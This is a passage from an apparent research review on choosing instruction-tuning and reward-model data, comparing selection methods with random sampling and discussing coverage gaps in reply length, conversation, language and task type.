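| ZIP (text that compresses poorly) | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| SelectIT (model's own quality ratings) | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
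| LESS (similarity to target examples) | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| Highest cross-entropy loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Five of the 24 results for the six methods are higher than the best of the five random runs, and ten are lower than the worst. If the methods were no better or worse than random selection, we would expect about four of each. The two methods that select for variety, DiverseEvol and ZIP, produced four of the five high results and only one of the ten low ones. However, their average advantage over random selection is less than a point, and ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 items.

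No method reached the usual threshold in Xia and colleagues' significance test, and they conclude that none was better than random selection. But the test appears to have pooled scores from very different benchmarks, which would make a real difference of a point or two almost impossible to detect.

They then tried choosing the highest-scoring items within each cluster instead of across the whole pool. This helped the weakest methods most. The score for selection by cross-entropy rose from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2 and from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama3. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity matters more than quality. But all four methods they combined with clustering still scored below the random average with both models, so clustering seems mostly to have reduced the harm caused by selecting too narrowly.

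Training on all of OpenHermes, about a hundred times as much data, raised the average by 1.6 points for Qwen2 and 4.2 for Llama3. For WildChat, the gains were 2.5 and 1.2. The larger datasets helped, but each extra item added very little.

Diddee and Ippolito reached a similar conclusion with smaller pools. They tested four selection methods on Dolly (15,000 items), Alpaca (52,000), a sample of FLAN (88,000) and an Evol-Instruct dataset (196,000), with budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 items. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the budget doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. Cherry was the best method on Dolly at 5,000 items and the worst at 10,000.

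Diddee and Ippolito also found that, as budgets grew, a method's score on AlpacaEval barely predicted its score on IFEval. A developer who chose a method by one test could therefore easily pick one that does poorly on the other.

Selecting data can also cost more than training on all of it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that choosing data from Alpaca with DEITA cost $34 in rented computing time, while tuning on the entire dataset cost $16. DEITA cost about twice as much as full tuning on three of the four pools. Selection still makes sense if a developer plans to reuse the subset many times, but it saves no money on the first training run.

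The methods did identify some useful items. When Diddee and Ippolito drew random samples only from items that none of the methods had chosen, models trained on them usually did worse than the others. Ordinary random samples probably did well partly because they included some of those useful items by chance.

### Why random samples are already varied

A random sample has roughly the same mix of requests as the pool. If a kind of request makes up a share *p* of the pool, a random sample of *n* items contains about *np* requests of that kind, and the probability that it contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. A random sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include any kind that makes up at least one in 1,000 items in the pool. Sampling at random from a broad pool therefore gives a broad sample without any measure of diversity.

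A random sample can be almost as diverse as a subset chosen for diversity. Bukharin and colleagues counted distinct verb-noun pairs in subsets of 3,000 Alpaca instructions, much as Wang and colleagues did for Self-Instruct. In the 2024 version of their paper, a random sample had 1,308 pairs and a subset that QDIT chose for diversity alone had 1,347, only 3% more.

Selecting by quality can easily make a dataset narrower than a random sample. The instructions selected from OpenHermes using IFD averaged only 42 tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that selecting by cross-entropy favored long responses, often to simple instructions.

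Deliberately spreading the sample across topics helps more when the budget is small or the pool is skewed. Suppose a pool covers 100 topics, but one topic accounts for 90% of the items and the other 99 share the rest equally. A random sample of 1,000 items will have about 900 from the common topic and will miss about 36 of the others. Taking ten items per topic would cover them all. With a budget of 10,000, a random sample already has about ten items for each rare topic, so spreading matters much less.

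QDIT's gains were largest with the least training data, and DEITA's lead similarly shrank as the budget grew. None of these studies varied the pool's skew while holding everything else fixed, so the case for spreading in skewed pools relies mostly on the arithmetic.

Spreading also leaves less data on common topics. In the example, an even split cuts the common topic from 900 items to ten. If 90% of users ask about that topic, the model may improve on rare requests but get worse for most users. A random sample from real user logs is probably a better starting point for average performance, while an evenly spread sample suits a developer who worries about failures on unusual prompts.

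### Coverage and depth together

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, argue that a method can beat random selection even at large budgets if it also considers how much each item teaches. Their method, Information Landscape Approximation (ILA), has three steps:

1. Embed every item and flatten the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map.
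2. Estimate each item's depth. This is the fall in the model's loss on the response after a little instruction tuning, divided by the response's length and multiplied by the number of skills or kinds of knowledge it requires.
3. Divide the map into as many cells as there are items in the budget, and keep the deepest item in each cell.

To test the idea, Wu and colleagues built 36 datasets of 20,000 items each with different levels of coverage and depth. Coverage was the number of occupied cells on the map, and depth was measured relative to other items in the same region. Coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation in the tuned models' loss on held-out items. However, the held-out items were a random sample of the same pool, so the result shows that coverage helps on similar material but not whether it helps on new kinds of request.

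Wu and colleagues compared ILA, DEITA and random selection by choosing subsets of 10,000 to 500,000 items from a pool of two million. ILA scored highest at every size on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. DEITA's advantage over random selection shrank as the subsets grew, and DEITA sometimes did worse than random selection.

As the random samples grew, their coverage and the resulting performance increased, while their average depth hardly changed. DEITA's subsets covered less of the map than random ones and were no deeper. Wu and colleagues infer that adding random items helps mainly by expanding coverage, but does so inefficiently because most new items fall in regions that are already crowded. Coverage would then explain much of the apparent benefit of dataset size, but the random samples can't separate the two effects because their coverage and size grew together.

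ILA also beat random selection on a pool of about 650,000 maths items. With 20,000 items, training on its selections gave 62.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 56.4% for random selection. With 100,000 items, the scores were 64.9% and 58.6%. Wu and colleagues think depth was more important than coverage here, so this gain is not strong evidence that spread helps.

### Matching the target task

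If a developer knows what the model will have to do, choosing similar data may work better than covering everything. LESS, a 2024 method, starts with a few examples of the target task. It compares how training on each candidate would change the model with how training on the target examples would change it:

score = sum over checkpoints of [ learning rate × cosine( target gradient, candidate gradient ) ]

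The checkpoints are copies of a model saved during a short warm-up on part of the pool. LESS uses a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, and it shrinks the gradients by random projection. If there are several target tasks, it ranks each candidate by its highest score on any of them and keeps the top candidates. Unlike G-Vendi, which uses gradients to find items that train the model in different ways, LESS uses them to find items that train it for the target tasks.

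Xia and colleagues' poor results for LESS are not a fair test of choosing data to fit a task. They wanted a general-purpose model, so they used 1,000 random items from the pool as the target, which gave LESS no particular task to match. They say that the method's performance depends heavily on the choice of target examples.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested target matching on a pool of more than five million items. Random selection beat all but two of the methods. The best method, RDS+, compares the model's internal representations of candidates with those of examples from the target tasks. When choosing data for several tasks at once, RDS+ beat random selection balanced across the pool's sources at every size. It scored 50.8 with 326,000 items, about 6% of the pool, compared with 50.9 for the entire pool. With over a million items, it did better than the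 entire pool.

These results reverse the usual pattern, in which clever selection helps most when the subset is small. When the computing time for selection is included, RDS+ was worthwhile only for subsets of roughly 326,000 items or more. For smaller subsets, a developer could do as well by using that computing time to train on more randomly chosen data.

Studies of targeted selection are hard to compare. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) points out that LESS, RDS+ and a third approach differ in how they represent items, how they measure similarity, which pool they draw from and how many items they choose. The evidence applies to tasks the developer named in advance, so a subset that closely matches today's tests could easily leave out requests nobody thought to include.

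### Keeping examples that depend on their instruction

Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose a different reason to keep an item, which is that its response depends on the particular instruction. A response that would be reasonable under many instructions teaches the model little about following the one it is paired with. For example, a short factual answer might satisfy both "answer the question" and "summarise the passage".

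To measure this, a model first writes several other instructions that a user might give for the same input, without seeing the response. The score then compares how probable the response is under the real instruction with its average probability under the alternatives:

score = log( p(response | real instruction, input) / average p(response | alternative instruction, input) )

If the probability is 0.2 under the real instruction, the score is 3.0 when the average under the alternatives is 0.01 and 0.22 when that average is 0.16. A second version uses the alternatives that fit the response best and gives extra credit to responses with high probability under the model.

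Kadasi and colleagues tuned three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on subsets of Alpaca, Dolly and a collection of 20 task types, then added up each model's scores on four tests. With 5% of the data, the best method beat random selection in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.7 points on the total, or less than 0.2 points per test. With 15%, the average gain was about 1.3 points on the total.

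These gains are probably overstated, because they come from comparing the best of several methods with a single random sample, and the best of several noisy results will usually look better than one result alone. Five of the nine winners at 5% reweighted examples instead of removing them. Kadasi and colleagues describe this as training on the full dataset, so these models may have seen far more data than those tuned on random samples.

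The idea is still useful for thinking about diversity, because a dataset could cover thousands of topics while rarely requiring the model to use the instruction, and no measure of distance between items would show this.

### Choosing varied solutions before reinforcement learning

The selection methods so far mostly choose which requests to include. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) instead studies which solutions to include when a developer plans to follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

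The method represents each solution by a "fingerprint" that records which kinds of reasoning step it uses, where they occur and which steps follow which. Fixed rules extract the fingerprint from the text without running a language model. The method then clusters the fingerprints, gives each cluster a share of the budget in proportion to its size, and uses farthest-point selection within each cluster. The proportional shares keep the pool's overall mixture, and farthest-point selection avoids near-copies.

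In the main experiment, they tuned the open model OLMo3-7B on either varied or similar solutions to puzzles and then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. They measured the share of problems that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts. On kinds of puzzle absent from the supervised data, the model trained on varied solutions led by 16.9 percentage points. Across all the test puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other solved.

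This comparison is between varied solutions and deliberately similar ones, so the gap is much larger than the gain a developer should expect over a random sample. The gap also comes from single training runs. On three released collections of reasoning solutions, the method had higher average performance than random selection and four other selection rules in every comparison, with relative gains of 1.2% to 10.8%. Choosing from 2.1 million solutions took about three hours on one ordinary computing node, compared with 64 to 232 hours of GPU time for methods based on embeddings or gradients.

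The explanation depends on how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favors the successful attempts over the failed ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. With a success probability of *p* and *G* attempts, the chance of a mixed result is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A model that solves every problem half the time gets both right and wrong answers on 99% of problems when it has eight attempts at each. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy but no mixed results. Varied solutions may help by giving the model some chance of success on more problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model tuned on varied maths solutions had mixed results on 35 of 64 problems, compared with 30 for the model tuned on similar solutions. This fits the explanation,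 but a difference of five problems is weak evidence.

Zhang, Wu and Li compared variety in solutions with variety in tasks. They tuned Qwen3-4B on a fixed number of puzzle solutions, written by either one or twelve models, and tested it on different puzzles after reinforcement learning. Using twelve models raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about 18 percentage points. Increasing the number of puzzle types in the supervised data from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when twelve models had written the solutions. The gain from using twelve models may have come from some of them writing better solutions. But in a separate test where one model wrote every solution, choosing varied solutions instead of similar ones still raised scores on maths benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points. For this kind of training, varying the solutions may help more than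 varying the types of problem.

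## What goes untrained when coverage has gaps

Selecting a subset of a data pool cannot add a kind of request that the pool lacks. Enlarging the pool does not help either if the new items are like the old ones. For example, Zhang and colleagues' Mistral-7B scored no better on IFEval with four times as much maths, code and logic data. Researchers have measured similar gaps in reply length, conversation, layout and language, some of which largely closed after a few dozen examples were added. Safety training can also fail to carry over to kinds of request that its data left out.

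### Long replies

In 2024, many models could read more than 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. The output of all eight levelled off at around 2,000 words, and they refused more often when asked for more than 10,000. Yet over 1% of the prompts in WildChat, a log of real ChatGPT conversations, asked for more than 2,000 words.

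To find the cause, Bai and colleagues made three versions of a set of 180,000 chat items, each with all replies above a certain length removed. They then tuned GLM-4-9B, an open model from Zhipu AI, on each version.

| Longest reply kept in training | Share of the data kept | Longest reply from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
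| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most informative because the datasets are almost the same size. They differ by about 3,400 items, and those items doubled the length the model could reach. Pretrained models have read far longer texts, so the limit came from the tuning data.

Only about 180 of the 180,000 items had replies of more than 2,000 words. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) also attributes the limit on output length to this scarcity. Existing models had the same limit, so generating more data with them would not have helped. Bai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o plan each text paragraph by paragraph and then write the paragraphs in order, with the earlier ones in its context. This produced texts of up to about 20,000 words. They used the method to answer 6,000 requests for long texts and added the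 answers to the original 180,000 items.

The test used 120 writing requests that specified a length. The length score is 100 if the text is exactly as long as requested, and falls to 0 if it is less than a third or more than four times that length.

| Training data | Under 500 words requested | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 general items | 83.8 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 0 |
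| The same, plus 6,000 planned long texts | 83.9 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| The same, plus 6,000 long texts from pretraining data | 80.1 | 77.9 | 18.1 | 0 |

The planned texts closed the gap and hardly changed performance on shorter requests. Long examples were not enough by themselves in the third row's dataset, for which Bai and colleagues took long texts from pretraining data and had a model invent a request that each might have answered. They attribute the failure to messy web text and invented requests that did not resemble real ones. Training apparently has to pair long replies with the kind of request that calls for them.

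The 180 long replies in the general data were too few to teach the behavior and 6,000 were enough, but the experiment doesn't show where the threshold lies between them. The weight each item gets in training also matters. If a developer averages the loss within each item first, each word of a long reply counts for much less than a word of a short one. Bai and colleagues found that this hurt performance on long texts, so they averaged over all tokens instead.

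After the fix, the new models still wrote at most 10,000 to 20,000 words, and fewer than 100 training texts had 20,000 words or more.

### Conversations, layouts and the model's own name

Far fewer examples were enough in *LIMA*. Its original 1,000 examples each paired one prompt with one response, so the tuning data included no multi-turn conversations. When Zhou and colleagues tested the model in ten live conversations, it could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges.

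They then collected 30 conversations, writing ten themselves and adapting 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They tuned the pretrained model again on all 1,030 examples and repeated the test with the same prompts. Failed replies fell from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The new model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

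Ten conversations are a small sample, but the drop in failures is too large to dismiss as luck. Thirty more single-turn examples would probably not have had this effect, since quality levelled off when Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many. The original model could already converse to some extent, which suggests that the new examples brought out an ability learned in pretraining and made it more reliable.

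The evidence on layout is weaker. The model often ignored requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points, so Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with formatting constraints, including a request for a product page with three named sections. They then tried a few questions and saw great improvement, but published only sample outputs, not scores. In one sample, a user asked for a marketing plan with five named parts. The model trained without the six examples used its own headings, while the one trained with them used the five requested headings in order, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

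Six examples may be enough to teach a model to use the headings it is given, but learning to follow exact constraints, such as a required word count, could take many more. Removing Tülu 3's persona data, which included nearly 30,000 examples with such constraints, sharply lowered the IFEval score, but that experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred would have been enough.

Some gaps concern facts that a model cannot have learned in pretraining, such as its own name. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Tülu 2 training mixture of 326,154 items included 140 handwritten examples for prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". The team also deleted items that mentioned other assistants, such as GPT-4 and Claude, because these would have contradicted the new examples. Adding more data generated by other companies' models would have made this problem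 worse.

### Languages other than English

Most instruction datasets are in English. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), Shaham, Herzig and colleagues tested how much this matters for PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They used Google Translate to translate 4,640 English items from LIMA and OpenAssistant into 11 other languages, including Arabic, Estonian and Swahili.

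For each language, the researchers compared a model's responses with those of a model tuned on the full dataset in that language. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses, and a score of 50 means the two models did equally well. Tuning in any single language helped in the others, and English gave the best average. Even Hindi, the worst choice, gave scores above 30 in nine of the other 11 languages.

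Shaham and colleagues then replaced 1% of the English items with items in the other languages. These 40 examples, about four per language, substantially improved scores in those languages. In a second experiment they used only five of the other languages, and scores also rose in six languages that were not in the tuning data.

They also split the same number of examples among one to six languages. Average scores on unseen languages rose with each added language until the fourth, reaching almost 50, and then stopped rising. This resembles the pattern in theory, where adding tasks helps until they cover what the tasks share. Training evenly on all 12 languages matched or beat single-language tuning in eight of them, although each language had only a twelfth as many examples. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, similarly found that one model tuned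 on several languages did as well as or better than a separate model for each, with the same amount of computation.

The result may not hold for every language, because all 12 were among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. Shaham and colleagues' model always replied in the language of the request, while models in earlier studies often did not. The researchers suspect that pretraining explains the difference, since the earlier studies used LLaMA, which was pretrained mostly on English. Translated English prompts also can't test how well a model handles requests that only speakers of a particular language would make.

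Later training can reopen a gap in coverage. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on Tülu 2 with UltraFeedback and tested the models on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. The score fell from 46.4 to 44.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 53.2 to 39.7 at 13 billion and from 53.6 to 35.8 at 70 billion. AlpacaEval win rates rose by 8 to 11 points over the same training, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed the loss. One possible cause is a lack of languages other than English in the preference data. Another is that TydiQA measures overlap with a reference answer, so a model that learned to give fuller answers could lose points in any language.

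### Broad data that lacks the tested task

A varied dataset can still lack what a test requires. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied tuning an open model on the outputs of a stronger one, ChatGPT. Their broad dataset had nearly 90,000 items, mostly conversations that users had shared online. The queries were quite different from one another, with an average overlap in wording of 8% between a query and its closest match, compared with 61% in a similarly sized sample of Super-NaturalInstructions.

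The narrow dataset covered only short factual questions. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 of them, starting from ten examples in Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
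| 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Tuning on the broad data made both models worse at this task, while tuning on the narrow data made them better. Adding more broad data also did little or nothing to improve scores on tests of general knowledge and coding, and sometimes lowered them.

Human judges, however, rated about 70% of the best broad model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before tuning and 81% after the most tuning. Judges without expertise in a subject could easily miss the factual errors.

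The table probably exaggerates how much the models learned or forgot. Natural Questions counts only answers that match the reference as correct, and the narrow dataset had answers only a few words long. A model could gain points by learning to answer briefly and lose them by learning to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of such tests. This is still a coverage effect, but the gap may have been more in the form of the answers than in the facts.

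Gaps in knowledge are much harder to fill than gaps in behavior. Thirty conversations helped LIMA because the pretrained model already knew what conversations look like, but a few thousand examples cannot supply facts a model never learned in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger pretrained model improved results far more than adding data. They also warn that training a model to state facts it does not know may teach it to guess.

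### Rare tasks

The gaps described so far each involve a known skill or format, but a dataset may also have thousands of rare kinds of request, each with too few examples to learn from. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, tried to fill many of these gaps at once. They pooled about 7 million existing items, had a language model tag the skills and knowledge each one requires, and kept 21,378 tags.

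A random sample of 50,000 items has about a 50% chance of missing a tag that appears only 100 times in the pool. Du and colleagues therefore took every item with a tag that appeared fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with tags that appeared 200 to 500 times. They also took items that required more than four skills or were difficult for a small model. A language model then wrote new, harder instructions from these roughly 1.2 million examples.

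LLaMA-3-8B tuned on the resulting 1.5 million instructions won 36.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The same base model tuned on GenQA's 6.5 million instructions won 9.1%. A larger dataset can therefore give much worse results, but these two datasets also differ in difficulty and in the source of their responses.

Comparisons at equal size separate these factors better. Du and colleagues tuned models on equal-sized samples from the original pool and from the selected starting examples. The selected examples gave higher scores on both AlpacaEval (6.4% versus 4.5%) and Arena-Hard (3.9% versus 3.5%). They also made subsets of 20,000 new instructions that differed in coverage, which they measured much as Wu and colleagues did. Scores rose with both coverage and instruction difficulty, and coverage seemed to matter somewhat more than difficulty at that size.

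These results support wide coverage in general, but both benchmarks test ordinary requests. Du and colleagues give no separate scores for rare tasks, so the experiments don't show whether the models got better at them or how many examples each task would need.

### Finding the gaps

A developer can look for gaps by sorting prompts into a taxonomy of the kinds of request a model should handle. For the reward-model prompts of its open Baichuan 2 models, the Chinese company Baichuan used a taxonomy with three levels, with 6 broad categories, 30 narrower ones and more than 200 at the finest level. It wanted the categories to cover every kind of user need and the prompts in each to be varied enough for the reward model to generalize. A developer can then count the prompts in each category and have a model write more for the categories that have too few.

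A taxonomy shows gaps only in the features it sorts by. If it sorts requests by subject, a category such as essay writing can look full even though no essay in it is longer than 2,000 words. A taxonomy of subjects also would not have shown LIMA's lack of conversations, since LIMA's prompts covered many topics.

Adding dimensions quickly makes a taxonomy unmanageable. With 200 categories, 12 languages, four length ranges and two formats (single requests and conversations), there are 19,200 combinations. A dataset of 10,000 prompts would leave at least 9,200 of them empty. But many of these gaps are harmless because models can transfer a skill from one combination to another, as PaLM 2 did with languages missing from its tuning data.

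Building categories from the data, as Du and colleagues did with their tags, avoids relying on researchers' imagination, but a kind of request that appears in no item will get no tag. Du and colleagues also treated tags that appeared fewer than 100 times as noise and discarded them, so their search for rare tasks missed the rarest ones.

Logs of real use can show what is missing from both kinds of taxonomy. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the task and subject of 94,145 conversation samples from ShareGPT, without a fixed list of labels. GPT-4 produced 13,783 task types, which they then grouped. Three people checked 100 samples and found no incorrect task labels, though some were only partly correct.

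They compared the results with 2,911 public English language-processing datasets. Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of those datasets, while almost all the user requests called for free-form writing. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues identified six kinds of request that the datasets largely neglected or treated quite differently:

| Kind of request | Share of ShareGPT samples | Example |
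|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | Explaining the use of metaphor in a poem |
| Evaluation | 4% | Scoring a CV against a list of rules |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Whether to help local or overseas charities |
| Advice | 3% | How to deal with a hostile parent |
| Planning | 2.7% | A road trip with stops to charge an electric car |
| Design | 2.5% | Ideas for a company logo |

No single kind is common, but together they make up nearly a quarter of the samples. The comparison is with academic datasets available in 2023, so it doesn't show that today's instruction data has the same gaps. ShareGPT is also a skewed record of what people want, because it contains only conversations that users chose to upload. In any log, users may also stop asking for things a model does badly, for example after requesting 10,000 words and twice receiving 1,500.

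In error analysis, the developer collects the model's responses to a set of test prompts, groups the bad ones by what went wrong, and writes training examples for each group. Zhou and colleagues found LIMA's problem with layouts this way, using their own development prompts. The developer can then avoid writing examples for kinds of request that the model already handles without them.

Du and colleagues automated the process. A tuned model answered a set of test questions, and a stronger model compared each answer with a reference, described the missing knowledge or skill, and wrote new instructions to address it. But they drew the test questions from the same distribution as their starting examples, so the method could reveal what the model had failed to learn from the data but not what the data had left out. Test prompts written by the developers have a similar problem. Two groups wrote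 LIMA's training and test prompts separately, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the groups gave them some shared assumptions. A kind of request that neither group thought of would be missing from both sets, and the model's failure on it would not show up in the results.

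## Reward models: wider prompts or more comparisons

Reward models can also have gaps in coverage, and these gaps can spread to models trained on their scores. A developer who can afford more preference data may collect judgements on new prompts or more judgements on existing ones. Researchers have compared these options at equal dataset size, but only for maths. The evidence on wider subject matter is harder to interpret, because datasets that cover more subjects usually also differ in who judged the responses and how carefully.

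### More maths questions or more solutions to each

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to a set of 11,000 maths questions. One series of runs used every question and varied the number of model-written solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from 1,375 to all 11,000. Both series range from about 55,000 to 440,000 solutions.

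In the test, the chat version of GLM-4-9B wrote several answers to each of 500 competition problems, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model's accuracy is the share of its picks that were correct. Raising the number of answers per problem from four to 64 makes a correct answer more likely to be among them, but it also adds wrong answers that the reward model might score highest.

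For the same total number of solutions, adding questions consistently worked better than adding solutions per question, and the advantage was larger with 64 answers to choose from than with four. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. Hou and colleagues advise collecting varied prompts before extra responses, especially when resources are limited.

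The variance calculation for prompts and responses predicts this result. At 55,000 solutions, the within-prompt term is the same for both designs, but the between-prompt term is eight times as large with 1,375 questions as with 11,000. If the within-prompt and between-prompt variances are equal, the design with fewer questions has about seven times the total variance of the other.

The comparison counts only solutions and leaves out the cost of new questions. If questions are expensive enough, buying several solutions to each may still be better.

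The result may also be weaker for preference pairs. For maths, Hou and colleagues trained the reward model to predict whether each solution was correct, so a question was useful even if all its solutions were correct. A preference pair needs one correct and one incorrect solution. If a model solves a question 90% of the time, there is a 41% chance that five solutions include both kinds, and a 98.5% chance that 40 solutions do. Collecting only a few solutions per question would therefore leave many easy questions without a usable pair.

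Hou and colleagues call the number of questions prompt diversity, but their experiment varies only the number of unique prompts within one subject, maths. Even a random eighth of the questions would probably include every common kind of maths problem. The experiment cannot show whether adding requests for poems or legal advice would help a reward model more than adding maths questions.

In another experiment, they trained some reward models on automatic labels for every step of a maths solution, instead of only for the final answer, and tested them on other subjects as well. These models were consistently better at choosing answers to maths problems, the only subject with step labels. Results on programming and science questions were mixed. A 9-billion-parameter model with step labels did better on programming and worse on science, and a 32-billion-parameter model did the reverse.

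### Four sources and one test

Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Each reward model was a single layer of weights on top of fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four models ranked the same test pairs from UltraFeedback.

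They also measured connectivity, which here means how well the training pairs cover the response differences that matter in the test. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Source of the 10,000 pairs | Accuracy | Connectivity × 10,000 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 9.0 | 11.3 |

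Changing the source of the pairs changed accuracy by eight points at the same dataset size. The standard errors are about half a point or less, so only the gap between the two safety datasets could easily be noise. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the safety datasets' weak results to a mismatch with the test, which shows up as low connectivity. SHP had the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, while UltraFeedback had fairly high connectivity and the largest margins.

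UltraFeedback also had an advantage unrelated to breadth, because its training pairs and the test pairs come from the same collection of prompts and the same pool of responding models. The other three datasets make a fairer comparison, and among them SHP led by about four points. Even this result depends on the test, since a reward model trained on safety comparisons might have come first on a test of safety prompts.

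Pukdee and colleagues took their test labels from a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025), rather than from people, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model. Skywork's developers trained it on pairs from more than 40 public sources, probably including UltraFeedback. If it picked up preferences peculiar to UltraFeedback, a model trained on UltraFeedback would score higher for sharing them.

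The connectivity values are hard to interpret. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test comparisons have the same distribution, so UltraFeedback's value should be close to 1, but the measured value is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. Connectivity depends on the direction of score variation that the training data covers worst. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so with only 10,000 training pairs, chance gaps in the sample may dominate the estimate. Connectivity also ranked the two safety datasets in the opposite order from accuracy, though their accuracies were close.

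The experiment is good evidence that the source of preference data matters, but weaker evidence that breadth does. A cleaner test would compare 10,000 pairs from one source with 2,500 from each of the four sources, on test sets drawn from all four.

### A small selection against larger mixtures

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued for small, carefully chosen datasets. The same team, at the Chinese company Kunlun, later produced Skywork-Reward-V2. They selected about 82,000 of 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets, then compared reward models trained on the selection, on all 378,000 pairs and on a separate mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs that includes a "Chat Hard" category of pairs designed to mislead a reward model.

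| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: average | Llama-3.1-8B: Chat Hard | Gemma-2-27B: average | Gemma-2-27B: Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 pairs, eight sources | 86.9 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| 378,000 pairs, seven datasets | 91.8 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| 82,000 selected from the 378,000 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

The smallest dataset gave the best averages, but it was not broader in subject matter. About 93% of the original 378,000 pairs came from Magpie's synthetic data. Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by another reward model's scores and kept the top 30% each of the maths and code pairs and the top 10% of everything else. Maths and code rose from about 37% of the Magpie pairs to 64%, as estimated from the numbers kept.

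This concentration apparently did not help with maths and code, since reasoning scores fell slightly, from 96.5 to 96.2 for the smaller model and from 96.7 to 96.1 for the larger one. Most of the gain came in Chat Hard. One likely cause is the larger share of OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response looks good but contains a specific error. As Liu and colleagues discarded Magpie pairs, OffsetBias rose from about 2% to 10% of the data.

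Overlap between training and test prompts does not explain the selection's lead. When Liu and colleagues learned that about 5,000 of their prompts might overlap with RewardBench, they removed those prompts and retrained, and the average scores rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points. They also found three times as many overlapping prompts in the 700,000-pair mixture.

The choice of benchmark matters much more. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve a reward model's results elsewhere. They trained a model on the same 700,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a harder second version of it, and five other benchmarks. The small dataset led on both versions of RewardBench, but on the other five benchmarks the 8-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 65.1, compared with 66.2 for the model trained on the 700,000 pairs.

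### Public datasets one at a time

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, and another on all of them together. Some of the datasets are themselves mixtures. The table gives the average score over the seven benchmarks for a selection of these models.

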